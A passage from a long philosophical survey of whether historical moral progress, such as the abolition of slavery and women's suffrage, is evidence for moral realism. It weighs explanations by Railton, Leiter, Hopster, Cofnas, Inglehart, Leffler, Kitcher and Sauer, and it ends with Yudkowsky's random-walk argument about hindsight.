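Discontent does not always lead to reform. People may have grown up wanting less than their interests require, or they may be too scattered to organise, or face overwhelming repression. Change becomes more likely when the group gains new resources, when the state weakens, or when people stop believing that change is impossible. Railton therefore cautiously expects that, in the long run and barring outside disturbances, there will be "an uneven secular trend" (secular here means long-term) towards including the interests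 of groups that can mobilise to some degree. In other circumstances he expects the opposite, even in the long run. He points out that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. In a later book, *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer makes the bolder claim that some mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement.

Railton's conditions protect his theory from counterexamples but make it harder to test. The theory explains a neglected group's revolt, and if the group stays quiet, one of the conditions must have been missing. He says the theory needs an informative account of when discontent turns into unrest, and he thinks social historians such as Barrington Moore and E. P. Thompson had begun to provide one.

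He also predicts, more specifically, that societies should agree early on rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, because nearly everyone has similar interests in these matters and can hurt others. They should agree later where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the position of women, and on what people owe to unrelated strangers. This seems to be roughly what happened, but one would also expect it if people only looked after themselves, since the powerful gain from a ban on theft and lose from a ban on slavery.

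### Slavery and social movements

Cohen (1997) applies a similar idea to slavery in *The arc of the moral universe*. He is concerned with the consequences of slavery's injustice itself, not simply those of some people thinking it wrong. According to Blake's (2012) review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen argues that slavery was unjust because it went against the material well-being, autonomy and dignity of slaves, and that the same facts made it difficult to maintain. They led slaves to resist in ways that were costly to their owners, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds.

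Cohen's idea of justice comes from the contractarian tradition of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who ask what terms people could reasonably agree to live under. Railton asks what would best serve everyone's interests. Slavery fails both tests, so its collapse cannot show which account of justice is correct.

Slavery's injustice also cannot explain the timing of abolition by itself, because slavery went against slaves' interests throughout the thousands of years it lasted. The injustice may help to explain why abolition happened, but we also need to know what triggered it. Historians disagree about this. One of them, Christopher Brown, argued on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that moral progress of this kind is far from inevitable.

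Blake thinks injustice is more durable than Cohen supposes, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. He regards economic inequality in the United States as unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote against policies that would reduce it, and he sees no sign that the inequality is weakening. He also asks what counts as the end of an institution. After federal troops left the South in 1877, Jim Crow segregation brought back much of what had made slavery repugnant. If Cohen's explanation covers only the end of legal slavery, it explains less than it first appears to.

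*How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (Luco 2019) relies more on people's moral thinking. Luco holds that moral facts are natural facts about what would impartially promote well-being in a population facing a social dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do, as when villagers overfish a shared lake. In Arvan's summary, moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, and it involves judging what would impartially promote well-being among people who interact. The population can grow, so the same thinking can extend to foreigners, slaves or women once people recognise that they all belong to one society. People who judge that slavery does not impartially promote well-being then have a motive to join a movement against it.

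Luco's account thus gives moral facts a causal role without relying on Huemer's a priori insight. But it depends heavily on what moral thinking evolved to do. If natural selection favoured loyalty to one's own side at least as much as impartiality, moral thinking would also help explain why so many people sincerely defended slavery in moral terms.

### Whether injustice adds anything to the explanation

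Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that Sturgeon and Harman argued about the wrong question. A moral fact might be relevant to an event without being part of the *best* explanation of it, and only the best explanation gives us a reason to believe in the things it mentions. Leiter judges explanations by how many kinds of fact they account for and how few special assumptions they need. He thinks moral explanations do badly by these standards. Sturgeon had said that Hitler would not have done all he did if he had not been morally depraved. Leiter says he would take "He was morally depraved" for a joke if it were offered as an explanation of Hitler's actions, because it only repeats what he wanted explained.

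He finds no moral facts in the usual histories of the end of American segregation either. These histories emphasise that black southerners moved north and gained real political power there, that segregation kept black veterans from using the benefits they had earned in the Second World War, and that the United States wanted allies in Africa and Asia during the Cold War.

The same objection applies to Cohen. Slavery frustrated the slaves' interests, the slaves resisted, and their resistance made slavery more expensive. Once we know this, learning that slavery was also *unjust* does not help us predict anything else, so the injustice seems to be like the illegality of the driver's speed. Using the word "interests" does not make the explanation a moral one either. Leiter suggests defining interests as what people would desire under appropriate conditions, which is close to Railton's definition,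 and one can say what people would desire without endorsing it. An antirealist can therefore accept Railton's whole mechanism.

One reply is that injustice and the neglect of people's interests are the same thing. Railton compares injustice to chemical valence, which describes how atoms combine. When physicists explained valence by the structure of atoms, nobody concluded that valence had never explained anything. Likewise, if injustice is the neglect of people's interests, it causes whatever that neglect causes. Leiter answers that equating the two is worth doing only if it improves our explanations, and that followers of Kant, among others, will reject Railton's definition of rightness.

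Leiter seems to be right about the evidence. History can show that neglecting people's interests causes unrest, but not that injustice consists in neglecting them. Railton admits that definitions cannot be proved, and asks readers to judge his by whether it fits how people use moral words and helps to build good theories. A realist and an antirealist who both accept his mechanism will give the historical trend the same probability, so the trend is not evidence for one view over the other.

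Another reply is that moral explanations are more general. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued that if we stopped using moral terms, we would miss some patterns, such as that honesty tends to produce trust. Similarly, if we only studied the detailed history of each revolt, we might miss what serfdom, slavery and the denial of the vote had in common. Leiter doubts that such patterns are reliable, since people often trust governments that have lied to them before. And even if a general explanation is better, "it neglected the interests of people who were able to resist" is about as general as "it was unjust". It is also more informative, because we can use it to predict when people won't revolt.

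Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, asks which property could be causing the unrest on Railton's theory. It could hardly be the fact that ideally informed and impartial people *would* disapprove of the society. Such people are rare or non-existent, and what they would think does not make anyone riot. It might instead be whatever features of the society would earn their disapproval, but these could vary so much from case to case that calling them all "wrong" would tell us little about their effects. Railton needs them to have something in common, and his suggestion is that wrong arrangements discount some group's interests. Sinclair considers three things this could mean:

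| Meaning of "discounting" interests | Is it the same as wrongness? | Does it explain unrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving them unsatisfied | No, because interests conflict and even the best policy leaves some unsatisfied | Yes |
| Not counting them equally | Plausibly | No, because a rich society could ignore a group when making laws and still satisfy its interests |
| Doing both | Plausibly | No better than leaving them unsatisfied |

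The American Civil War illustrates the problem in the top row. Some slaves revolted against slavery, which frustrated their interests, and eleven states seceded when the prospect of abolition threatened the interests of slave owners. Frustrated or threatened interests help to explain both the slave revolts and secession, whereas injustice explains only the slave revolts.

Sinclair's verdict on the bottom row is more doubtful. He assumes that people will be equally restless whether rulers ignore their interests or consider them and then override them. But when the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, he found that their support for the authorities depended more on whether they thought they were treated fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. Being ignored may therefore have effects of its own. This helps Railton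 only a little, because Tyler's finding is about people's beliefs about fairness, and Railton wanted injustice to have effects that do not depend on such beliefs.

Sinclair suggests that Railton could keep his definition and claim less for it. Moral facts would then explain people's moral judgements, as they do in Luco's account, without directly explaining unrest or reform. Someone raised to think a practice is right might learn that informed and impartial people would disapprove of it and change her mind. This would be enough for moral knowledge, but a revolt would no longer be direct evidence of a moral fact.

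### Groups that cannot mobilise

If reform depends on pressure from neglected groups, beings that cannot exert pressure should gain much less. Railton recognises that this makes children and future generations a special problem. He thinks these groups gain when other people come to include them in their own interests, much as people look after their future selves, who cannot exert pressure either. Adults may also have mixed motives for helping children. In the 1830s, many British mill workers who campaigned for shorter hours for children hoped to shorten their own hours too, because the mills could not easily run without the children.

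Animals fit the theory even less well. Railton describes his moral point of view as impartial but human, and his definition of interests is hard to apply to a hen, because it is unclear whether an animal with complete information and perfect reasoning would still be a hen, or what it would want.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that modern morality has gone beyond strategic concern, meaning concern only for those who can return a favour or cause trouble. Defenders of human rights extend them to infants and people with severe disabilities, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, though animals cannot put pressure on lawmakers. Pressure from the neglected group cannot explain these changes, so it explains at most part of the trend, and sympathy or argument must explain the rest.

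On the other hand, the number of animals in factory farms has grown while concern for animals has spread. This mixed result is roughly what Railton should expect if sympathy leads people to help those who cannot help themselves, but seldom when helping requires a large sacrifice. It is still awkward for him as a realist, because a process that tracked injustice would respond most to the groups whose interests suffered most, and the process he describes responds most to the groups that can make trouble. A commenter in an online discussion of *Moral bias and corrective practices*, an article about American abolition, says that if groups can improve their treatment only by mass resistance, that is very bad news for animals and people not yet born.

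### Enlightened self-interest

Arvan holds that moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest, so he can accept Cofnas's claim that people resisted oppression out of self-interest. Oppression is bad for the oppressed, and Arvan argues that it is also bad for their oppressors in the long run, because the oppressed tend to rebel. If so, people who became more liberal out of self-interest were moving towards the moral truth.

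Arvan thinks this view can be tested against history because its defenders disagree about the mechanism. David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods have reason to accept a fair bargain about harms that markets do not prevent, such as pollution. Arvan emphasises that people cannot foresee their own futures, so breaking moral norms is risky. Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people learn from repeated bargaining and settle on roughly equal shares. Historians could in principle find that only one of these processes drove reform.

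Such a finding would explain why people became more liberal, but it would not show that morality consists in serving one's own ends. Arvan also concedes that some kings and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and says this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Railton can say that such a slaveholder acts wrongly even if he has no reason of his own to stop, because wrongness depends on the slaves' interests as well as his. This account is closer to what most people mean when they call slavery wrong.

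Arvan argues that because natural facts describe how things are, Luco can only get from them to how people *ought* to act by appealing to non-natural moral facts or to self-interest. But Railton takes a third option, identifying rightness with a natural fact and accepting that some rational people may have no reason to care about it.

### What a learner could measure

Railton thinks we can use history as "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve everyone's interests, and under what conditions. Someone who accepted his definition could look for signs that a society was neglecting some group, such as how many people try to escape, how much the authorities spend on guards, and whether people's wants change once they are better informed or have somewhere else to go. The American slave states maintained patrols, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials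 to help return people who had escaped to free states. Someone could learn from this, without first assuming that slavery was wrong, that it went against the slaves' interests.

This also helps answer an objection in *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, which argues that robust realists can avoid worries about human error only by supposing that people can now discern all the moral facts. Railton's learner can find out that a particular practice is hurting people without knowing all the moral facts. But the evidence is too coarse to decide between similar theories. Railton admits that we could not use it to decide whether to maximise the total good or distribute it more evenly, or whether a person's good is just pleasure.

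Unrest can also be a misleading sign of injustice, and so can its absence. The secession of the slave states showed that slaveholders' interests were threatened, but not that they were being treated unjustly. And a society may be calm because its members are content, or because they have learned not to want anything better. A woman whose upbringing taught her that politics was for men may never have wanted the vote. To tell these cases apart, a learner would need other evidence of her interests, such as her health or the choices of similar women who grew up with more freedom. This is difficult because, as Railton notes, giving people the information they lack may change the desires one is trying to measure.

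An injustice that produces no resistance would therefore be easy to miss, and it might last for that reason. For example, hens do not organise against their treatment, and people who are not yet born cannot run away or go on strike, however badly present decisions affect them.

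## Explanations that need no independent moral facts

Huemer argues that it would be a large coincidence for so many moral changes to go in the same direction unless people were recognising moral truths. Several philosophers and social scientists reply that ordinary causes connect the changes. They disagree about which cause matters most, and about whether such explanations are compatible with moral truth.

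### Connected changes

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, points out that a coincidence needs a special explanation only if the events are independent. He argues that these moral changes were not independent.

First, the changes influenced one another. Slavery in the Americas was a racist practice, so opposition to slavery encouraged opposition to racism, and vice versa. American campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights, though they did not always support each other. Countries also influenced one another by example, force and negotiation. The members of the United Nations negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, rather than each arriving at the same list independently. It passed in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight countries abstaining, including South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union.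 Hopster admits that mutual influence explains why the changes shared a direction, but not why the direction was liberal.

Second, the changes shared causes. Many societies became richer, healthier and better educated in the same period, and many lived through the same wars. After Nazi rule, racial hierarchy became much harder to defend in Europe. New technology also mattered. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* cites research by the economist Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues, who call household appliances such as the washing machine "engines of liberation" because they made it easier for women to take paid work.

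Third, similar problems tend to produce similar norms. People in an industrial, well-connected world often have to deal with strangers of other nationalities and religions, and norms of equal treatment make this easier. Hopster therefore thinks realists and antirealists should both expect some convergence. If he is right, the two probabilities in the odds formula are closer than Huemer supposes, and convergence is weaker evidence for realism.

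The third step does less than the other two to explain why the shared norms were liberal. Germany and Japan were industrial countries with good communications in 1938, and both had become less liberal. South Africa industrialised under racial segregation, and its pass laws helped mine owners to keep black workers' wages low. Hopster explains the liberal direction partly by the defeat of Nazi Germany and the collapse of the Soviet Union. But if those events made the shared norms liberal, a different outcome might have led countries to agree on different values.

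Hopster also says that antirealist explanations are better because they can account for moral regress as well as progress. But a theory that fits liberalisation, stagnation and the spread of fascism equally well gives each a probability of only about a third. Liberalisation would be stronger evidence for a theory that made it more likely. For liberalisation to support their explanations more strongly, antirealists need a specific cause that pushes societies in a liberal direction.

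### Consistency reasoning

Antirealists also have to explain how moral argument changes people's minds. Logic alone does not require anyone to care about people outside their own group. Huemer thinks people come to care about outsiders through intuition, while Hopster suggests they do so through what Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning, which means trying to treat like cases alike.

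Kumar gives the example of a dog owner who eats meat. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. She thinks dog fighting is wrong.
2. She thinks it is acceptable to buy meat from factory farms.
3. A vegetarian friend asks her what the moral difference is. She says that people enjoy meat, but people enjoy dog fights too.
4. She now has to find a better answer, stop condemning dog fighting, or start condemning factory farming.

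Kumar thinks that a dog owner who can't find a relevant difference between dog fighting and factory farming is more likely to change her mind about factory farming than about dog fighting. On Campbell and Kumar's account, the two cases seem alike to her because of a quick, emotional response, and she then uses slower, conscious reasoning to resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* calls this a more optimistic view of people's clashing moral responses, since it treats consistency reasoning as a good way to deal with them. The dog owner doesn't need access to any moral fact beyond her own attitudes to reason this way.

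But consistency alone doesn't determine which attitude she should give up. The philosopher Guy Kahane makes a similar point about lawns. If there is no relevant difference between my lawn and yours, I still don't know whether to start mowing yours or stop mowing mine. Defenders of slavery also appealed to consistency. *Moral Teleology*, drawing on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, reports that when abolitionists objected that slaves were dependent and had no political rights, defenders replied that the same was true of women. Many people today would treat that comparison as an argument for women's rights.

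Hopster accepts that consistency reasoning can make people less inclusive as well as more so, depending on which judgement they hold more firmly. The dog owner firmly opposes dog fighting because she loves her dog, but if she made her living from dog fights, the same comparison might reassure her. So antirealists still need to explain why, over the last few centuries, people so often kept the more inclusive judgement.

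### Majorities and their interests

Cofnas's explanation is that most people in any society gain from being treated as equals and protected from violence, so there is always some pressure for liberal norms. He supports this with a history that begins with chimpanzees, whose groups have a dominant male. Early human groups were probably similar until the weaker men banded together to stop anyone from dominating them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy". According to the studies Cofnas cites, no known society of nomadic foragers lets one man give orders to another, and all have strict rules for sharing meat.

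Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, supported much larger populations, which needed leaders. Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets found that in six historical empires, each tenfold increase in population came with one more level of hierarchy. Farming societies could also maintain armies, and they killed or absorbed nearby foragers. Hierarchy therefore spread even though most people did not benefit from it. When majorities later gained some power, they often used it to demand better treatment, so the liberal trend is partly a return to older norms. The historian Ian Morris describes a similar pattern, in which foragers value equality, farmers value hierarchy, and societies that run on fossil fuels value equality again.

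The evidence about early foragers is indirect, since it comes mainly from groups that anthropologists observed in the twentieth century. But Cofnas's explanation of modern reforms does not depend heavily on that evidence. It mainly requires that people dislike being dominated and resist when they can.

Self-interest most easily explains why a group demands rights for itself. It is harder to explain why rights spread to everyone in a society, and harder still to explain why people come to care about foreigners. Cofnas suggests that one group's success encourages others to make similar demands. The American revolutionaries declared that all men are created equal but did not free their slaves. In Massachusetts, an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard that the state's new constitution called all men free and equal, sued for her freedom, and won. Cofnas argues that if the revolutionaries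 had recognised a moral truth, they would have applied it to slaves too. This inference seems hasty, because people often accept a principle but fail to apply it when doing so would be against their interests. Self-interest also explains Freeman's lawsuit better than the court's decision in her favour. Cofnas assumes that the court was receptive because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement, and he attributes white opposition to slavery largely to empathy.

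On his account, empathy has more influence as societies become less violent, because people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it. Europeans once gathered to watch executioners torture people to death. Later they watched hangings, which governments then moved indoors, and eventually many countries abolished the death penalty. Such feelings may also help norms survive, as Nichols suggested. He found that medieval rules of etiquette were more likely to survive if they banned something disgusting.

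Popular feeling does not explain every step, however. French politicians abolished the death penalty in 1981, even though polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it. This fits Huemer's account of reformers better than Cofnas's account of majorities.

Cofnas explains the decline of war without appealing to any change in moral beliefs. Two groups may both want peace, yet each may attack first because it fears the other will. A government strong enough to punish attackers removes that fear. After the Australian administration stopped the fighting in part of New Guinea, one man said that "a man could now eat without looking over his shoulder". He could prefer peace without discovering that war is wrong.

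Concern for foreigners has grown less than concern for fellow citizens, as Cofnas's theory predicts. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% said the government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6% said it spent too little, although aid was less than 1% of the federal budget.

### Whether empathy tracks moral truth

Even if empathy led people to oppose cruelty, it might also be how they learned that cruelty is wrong. The philosopher Colin Marshall defends such a view in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018). Cofnas replies that natural selection can fully explain empathy, which makes animals help their relatives and companions who may return the favour. This explanation does not involve moral truth, so Cofnas thinks realists must show that empathy tracks it.

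Empathy can be reliable even though it evolved. Eyesight also evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, and it did so by showing them what was really there. Seeing a leopard was useful only if there was a leopard. Similarly, a mother's empathy was useful only if it responded to real distress in her child, so empathy does track other people's distress. But the evolutionary explanation works whether or not that distress is morally bad.

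How much this matters depends on the kind of realism. If wrongness consists partly in harming people, as many naturalists think, then people can detect part of what makes an act wrong through empathy. A non-naturalist needs some further way of knowing that distress matters morally.

Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, supports the naturalist reply with research on how parents discipline children. Some parents use threats or punishment, some withdraw affection, and some point out how the child's behaviour has hurt someone. Psychologists found that children are most likely to make a moral norm their own if their parents mainly use the last method. Rottschaefer concludes that the harm itself helps to produce the child's moral belief. This is a good reply to Harman's suggestion that upbringing explains moral reactions without appeal to moral facts, because this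 kind of upbringing works by drawing attention to harm. But parents also choose which harms to point out, so a slaveholder might teach his daughter not to hurt her brother and never mention the harm done to slaves.

Empathy is also fallible. People can feel almost nothing for an enemy, and they may wince when a nurse vaccinates a child, though the nurse is doing nothing wrong. Rottschaefer accepts that moral emotions are only fallible evidence, which people must interpret through reasoning and discussion. On this view, people who felt more empathy for slaves or prisoners learned more about how they suffered. Cofnas's argument is a serious problem for anyone who treats empathy as direct perception of moral facts, but not for someone who uses it to find out who is being hurt.

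### Threat

Buchanan and Powell link safety to inclusiveness by treating exclusive morality as an "adaptively plastic" trait, meaning one that develops differently in different conditions. Some water fleas, for example, grow protective spines if predators are nearby. For our ancestors, outsiders could bring disease, compete for food or attack, but they could also be partners for trade or marriage. Hostility was advantageous in the first situation and friendliness in the second. As societies became safer and richer, people saw fewer signs of danger and gave outsiders more moral weight.

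This hypothesis avoids Huemer's objection that rich societies are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a response to them. The danger from outsiders varied throughout human history, so selection could have produced a response to it, and modern wealth could now affect that response. The hypothesis also helps explain moral regress, since people can be wrong about who is dangerous. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, for example, radio broadcasters called the Tutsi cockroaches and described them to listeners as a deadly enemy.

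Cofnas objects that men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men thought they were dangerous. The same is true of farm animals. Less fear may allow people to care about outsiders, but it does not explain growing concern for those who never seemed threatening. It also does not show whether moral beliefs are more accurate when people feel afraid or when they feel safe. Fear may stop people from seeing that outsiders matter, but a critic of liberalism could equally say that comfort makes people careless about real dangers.

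### Wealth and modernisation

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about 100 countries since 1981, and found that countries' values differ along two main dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance, gender equality and personal freedom. They argue that industrialisation mainly makes societies more secular, while the later growth of service and knowledge work mainly encourages self-expression. This may help explain why some industrial countries of the 1930s were so illiberal.

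Inglehart thinks people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about freedom for the rest of their lives, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Changes in work also affect values. In a passage quoted in *Moral Teleology*, Inglehart says that economic development leads people to deal with each other less through command and obedience and more through bargaining.

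Hanson uses research of this kind against Huemer in his post on Overcoming Bias. He says that one of the two main factors in national values is closely related to wealth and covers many of the changes on Huemer's list. Richer countries score higher on this factor, countries' scores rise as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth comes with an unusual jump in score. Yet within a single country, he says, people with these values are not richer on average. Saving is also related to wealth differently within countries than between them, since rich people save a larger share of their income than their neighbours, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones.

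Comparing rich and poor people within a society, and rich and poor societies with each other, helps test whether wealth makes people liberal through personal comfort or through something a whole society shares, such as good schools or low crime. If personal comfort is the cause, the rich should be the most liberal people in every country. If shared conditions are the cause, a poor Dane could be more liberal than a rich Pakistani. Hanson thinks moral learning predicts neither pattern, because people can learn from the rest of the world, so a moral discovery should spread to poor countries as well as rich ones. He concludes that wealth explains the data far better than moral learning does.

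The data are less tidy than this suggests. Hanson gives no figures. Inglehart and Welzel found that better-educated people tend to hold self-expression values more strongly than their compatriots, although the differences between countries are larger. Oil-rich Kuwait is much less liberal than its income would suggest, and countries with a Protestant past tend to be more liberal than other countries of similar wealth. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that rich countries are more likely to be democracies, but countries whose incomes grew faster after the Second World War did not become more democratic than others. Older differences between countries may have produced both wealth and democracy.

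Even if wealth causes liberal values, it might do so by helping people to learn. People in rich countries also know more about bacteria, because wealth pays for schools and laboratories, but that is no reason to doubt that bacteria exist. Hanson's test counts against the idea that good moral arguments spread easily by themselves, but not against a realist who thinks that people need education and security before they can judge such arguments well.

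The explanations can also be compared by asking where liberal values should be strongest, and what should weaken them:

| Explanation | Where liberal values should be strongest | What should weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| Hopster: influence and shared history | Countries with close ties to liberal powers | The decline of those powers |
| Cofnas: majority interests and empathy | Peaceful countries where majorities have power | Loss of that power, or more violence |
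| Buchanan and Powell: low threat | Places where outsiders seem harmless | War, epidemics or frightening propaganda |
| Inglehart and Welzel: modernisation | Rich countries with many service and knowledge jobs | Long economic decline |

The same countries often meet all four conditions, which makes it hard to choose between the explanations. Denmark, for example, is rich, peaceful and democratic, and has close ties to other liberal countries. Countries that meet only some of the conditions are more informative. Kuwait, for instance, is rich and allied with the United States but is not a full democracy.

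### Leffler's dilemma

In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (2023), Leffler uses such explanations to argue against non-naturalist realism. He extends an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street, who held that realists cannot explain how natural selection would have led people to moral truths that are independent of their minds. Leffler replaces natural selection with contingent influences in general. By these he means influences that can change moral attitudes without reliably connecting them to non-natural moral facts. His examples include conformity, prejudice and the desire to look good in public. The argument runs roughly as follows:

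1. Contingent influences shape people's moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences have some relation to non-natural moral facts, or they do not.
3. If they do not, they have almost certainly led people away from those facts.
4. If they do, they tend to give people moral knowledge, but a good explanation of moral progress is unlikely to include such a relation.
5. So people do not know the non-natural moral facts.
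6. Non-naturalist realism requires that people know some of them, so it is false.

Leffler's definition of "contingent" makes the first premise harder to establish than it looks. He has to show that cultural influences on moral beliefs are unreliable, not just that they exist, because Huemer agrees that they exist and thinks that culture can pass on what insightful reformers have discovered. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Leffler supports it by arguing that Huemer's explanation does worse than a social-scientific one by the usual standards for theories. Huemer's explanation is hard to test, and it adds non-natural facts and a special way of knowing them, neither of which appears in the rest of social science. The final step also doesn't rule out the view that non-natural moral facts exist but nobody knows them.

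Some non-naturalists answer Street by looking for a third factor that links beliefs to moral facts. David Enoch supposes that survival is good. Natural selection led people to value survival, so it led them to a true belief, even though the goodness of survival had no effect on anyone. Leffler replies that this will not work for culture, because almost any moral view can become fashionable. But if Cofnas is right, majorities push norms towards serving their own interests. A non-naturalist could then suppose that people's interests matter morally and conclude that this pressure tends to bring norms closer to the truth. This reply assumes a moral claim, just as Enoch's does, and a sceptic will reject it for that reason.

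Naturalist realism escapes the dilemma because it allows moral facts, such as facts about the suffering of slaves, to influence what people believe. Constructivists also escape it. They think moral truths depend in some way on the attitudes or reasoning of people who value things, so they do not have to explain how attitudes came to match facts that are independent of them. Leffler also exempts some expressivists, who think moral claims express attitudes but can still be called true.

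Leffler assumes that moral progress is real and that people have some moral knowledge, so his argument doesn't support philosophers who deny these things. Hopster counts constructivists as antirealists because they deny that moral truths are independent of minds, so someone could accept both Hopster's explanation of the trend and Leffler's claim that people have learned moral truths.

### Progress as solving problems

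If there are no independent moral facts, we need another way to say what makes a change an improvement. Philip Kitcher offers one in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to live in them peacefully. Ignoring each other's needs, which Kitcher calls an altruism failure, often led to fights and a long process of making peace. Moral rules reduced these failures. On his view, morality is therefore like a tool, and it progresses when it does its job better. A tool can improve without becoming more true, and *Moral Teleology* gives wheels as an example.

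Kitcher also argues that history does not support realism. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, felt uneasy about slavery, reflected on it in religious terms and discussed it with other Quakers. Kitcher finds no point in such cases at which a reformer discovered a new moral truth. Woolman could see that slaves suffered, but knowing that slavery is wrong requires more than seeing their suffering.

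Rottschaefer replies that Kitcher faces a similar gap, because Woolman's unease might have led to a different moral code without leading to a better one. Kitcher answers that such feelings respond to problems that nearly all human beings share, so they are not arbitrary. But Rottschaefer says this concedes the realist's main point, that there are facts, independent of opinion, about whether one code is better than another. People need food, shelter and protection from violence whatever their moral code says, and believing that a code meets these needs does not make it so.

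Rottschaefer is right that a code can fail even if everyone thinks it works, but a code can also do its job well without being morally good. A prison gang's rules, for example, may greatly reduce fighting among its members. To call this moral progress, we have to decide whose problems count and whether the gang's victims matter. The philosopher Catherine Wilson makes a related objection to Kitcher, that a society may be more stable if it assigns people to rigid social roles. Kitcher counts wider opportunities as progress, but this doesn't obviously follow from the original function of morality. It may instead reflect values he and his readers already hold.

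Amanda Roth, who also defines progress as solving problems, uses the example of teenage pregnancy. Sterilising all teenagers would end it, but Roth says a solution does not count if it creates worse problems. This condition is sensible, but people need values to judge which problems are worse.

Sauer is more interested in why progress happens. He judges it by familiar standards such as well-being, equality and freedom, and argues in *Moral Teleology* that social change is biased towards meeting them. People can copy their neighbours' institutions or move somewhere that treats them better, so good institutions tend to spread. In medieval Magdeburg, for example, the law stopped holding a man responsible for a murder committed by his son. The city prospered, and over the following centuries more than 80 others copied its charter and laws. Sauer calls this "teleology without goals", because societies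 tend to improve without heading for any final state.

The spread of farming is a problem for this theory. According to Cofnas, hierarchical societies replaced more equal ones for thousands of years because they were better at war. Sauer agrees that farming brought a long period of misery, and he does not expect improvement to be steady. But then the bias towards improvement depends on conditions, especially whether people are free to leave. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its citizens were leaving, and slaves could seldom move to a society that would treat them better.

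Sauer also denies that there is any moral convergence for realists to explain, because he thinks people in all cultures have always shared the same basic values. This may be true of very general values such as fairness, but slaveholders and abolitionists could both value fairness while disagreeing about whether it applied to slaves. Shared basic values may help explain why that disagreement has largely disappeared, but an explanation is still needed.

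### Rivals to moral truth or ways of learning it

Hopster argues that if ordinary causes explain the trend, moral truths are redundant and historians should leave them out. But ordinary causes can also be how people learn something. People learned about bacteria through schools and laboratories, yet bacteria are still part of the explanation for what people believe about them, because bacteria produced what scientists saw through their microscopes.

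We can ask whether a cause would have spread a moral belief just as well if the practice it concerns had affected people differently. The American victory in 1945 would have helped to spread American values whatever they were, and people conform to bad norms as readily as to good ones. Other causes depend more on how people are treated. Hopster says that attitudes to slavery, racism and sexism changed as excluded groups joined the moral discussion, and counts this as support for antirealism. We should also expect this change if those groups knew things about their own treatment that others had missed.

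Naturalists can therefore treat some of these causes as ways of learning moral truths. Constructivists can say something similar about consistency reasoning, through which people may learn what their own values commit them to. Non-naturalists have to add that people recognise by intuition that suffering and unequal treatment matter morally. Antirealists can accept that people learned a great deal about suffering but deny that they learned any moral truth independent of their attitudes.

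The same reform can have different causes in different countries. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after almost a quarter of its adult European women had signed a petition for it. Japanese women had also campaigned for the vote, but they gained it only in 1945, under American occupation. The two reforms count equally in a tally of countries with women's suffrage, but New Zealand's reform is much better evidence that people had learned something from the excluded women.

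## Telling progress from fashion and hindsight

People judge the past by the values they hold now. Even if moral values changed at random, each generation would disagree with its distant ancestors about much more than it did with its parents. It could easily conclude that morality had been improving for centuries and was now nearly right. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, and unlike the explanations from wealth, empathy or power, it works without explaining why values change.

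### A random walk towards the present

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, makes this point with a random walk. Imagine that a single number describes a society's moral views, and that every decade it takes a random step up or down. The difference between the society's views at some past date and its views today is the sum of all the steps in between. Some of those steps cancel out, so the difference grows more slowly than the number of steps:

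expected squared distance = number of steps × variance per step

Squaring the sum of the steps gives the square of each step plus the products of different steps, and those products average to zero if the steps are independent. If a typical step is one unit per decade, the typical distance is the square root of the number of decades. The table compares this with a society that moves one unit in the same direction every decade.

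| Age of the view | Typical distance from today, random walk | Distance from today, steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| 100 years | 3.2 | 10 |
| 300 years | 5.5 | 30 |

A person at the end of the random walk would see past views coming steadily closer to her own. But someone living 300 years earlier would have seen the same pattern leading up to quite different values, and views 300 years later will typically be as far from hers as views 300 years earlier were. Yudkowsky imagines a chart of the difference between past and present, which shrinks to zero as it reaches today. Anyone who extrapolated it would predict that the future will be "even less different from the present than the present".

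A simple random walk does not explain why values would keep moving in one direction. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 24 out of 30 go the same way is about 1 in 700. Nor does a random walk explain why views on slavery, torture and women's rights would move together. So the coherence, persistence and reach of Huemer's trend are good evidence against this simple model, as long as one can describe the trend's direction without looking at where it ended. The description has to be something like "towards equality", because any random walk would have moved every issue "towards what we now believe".

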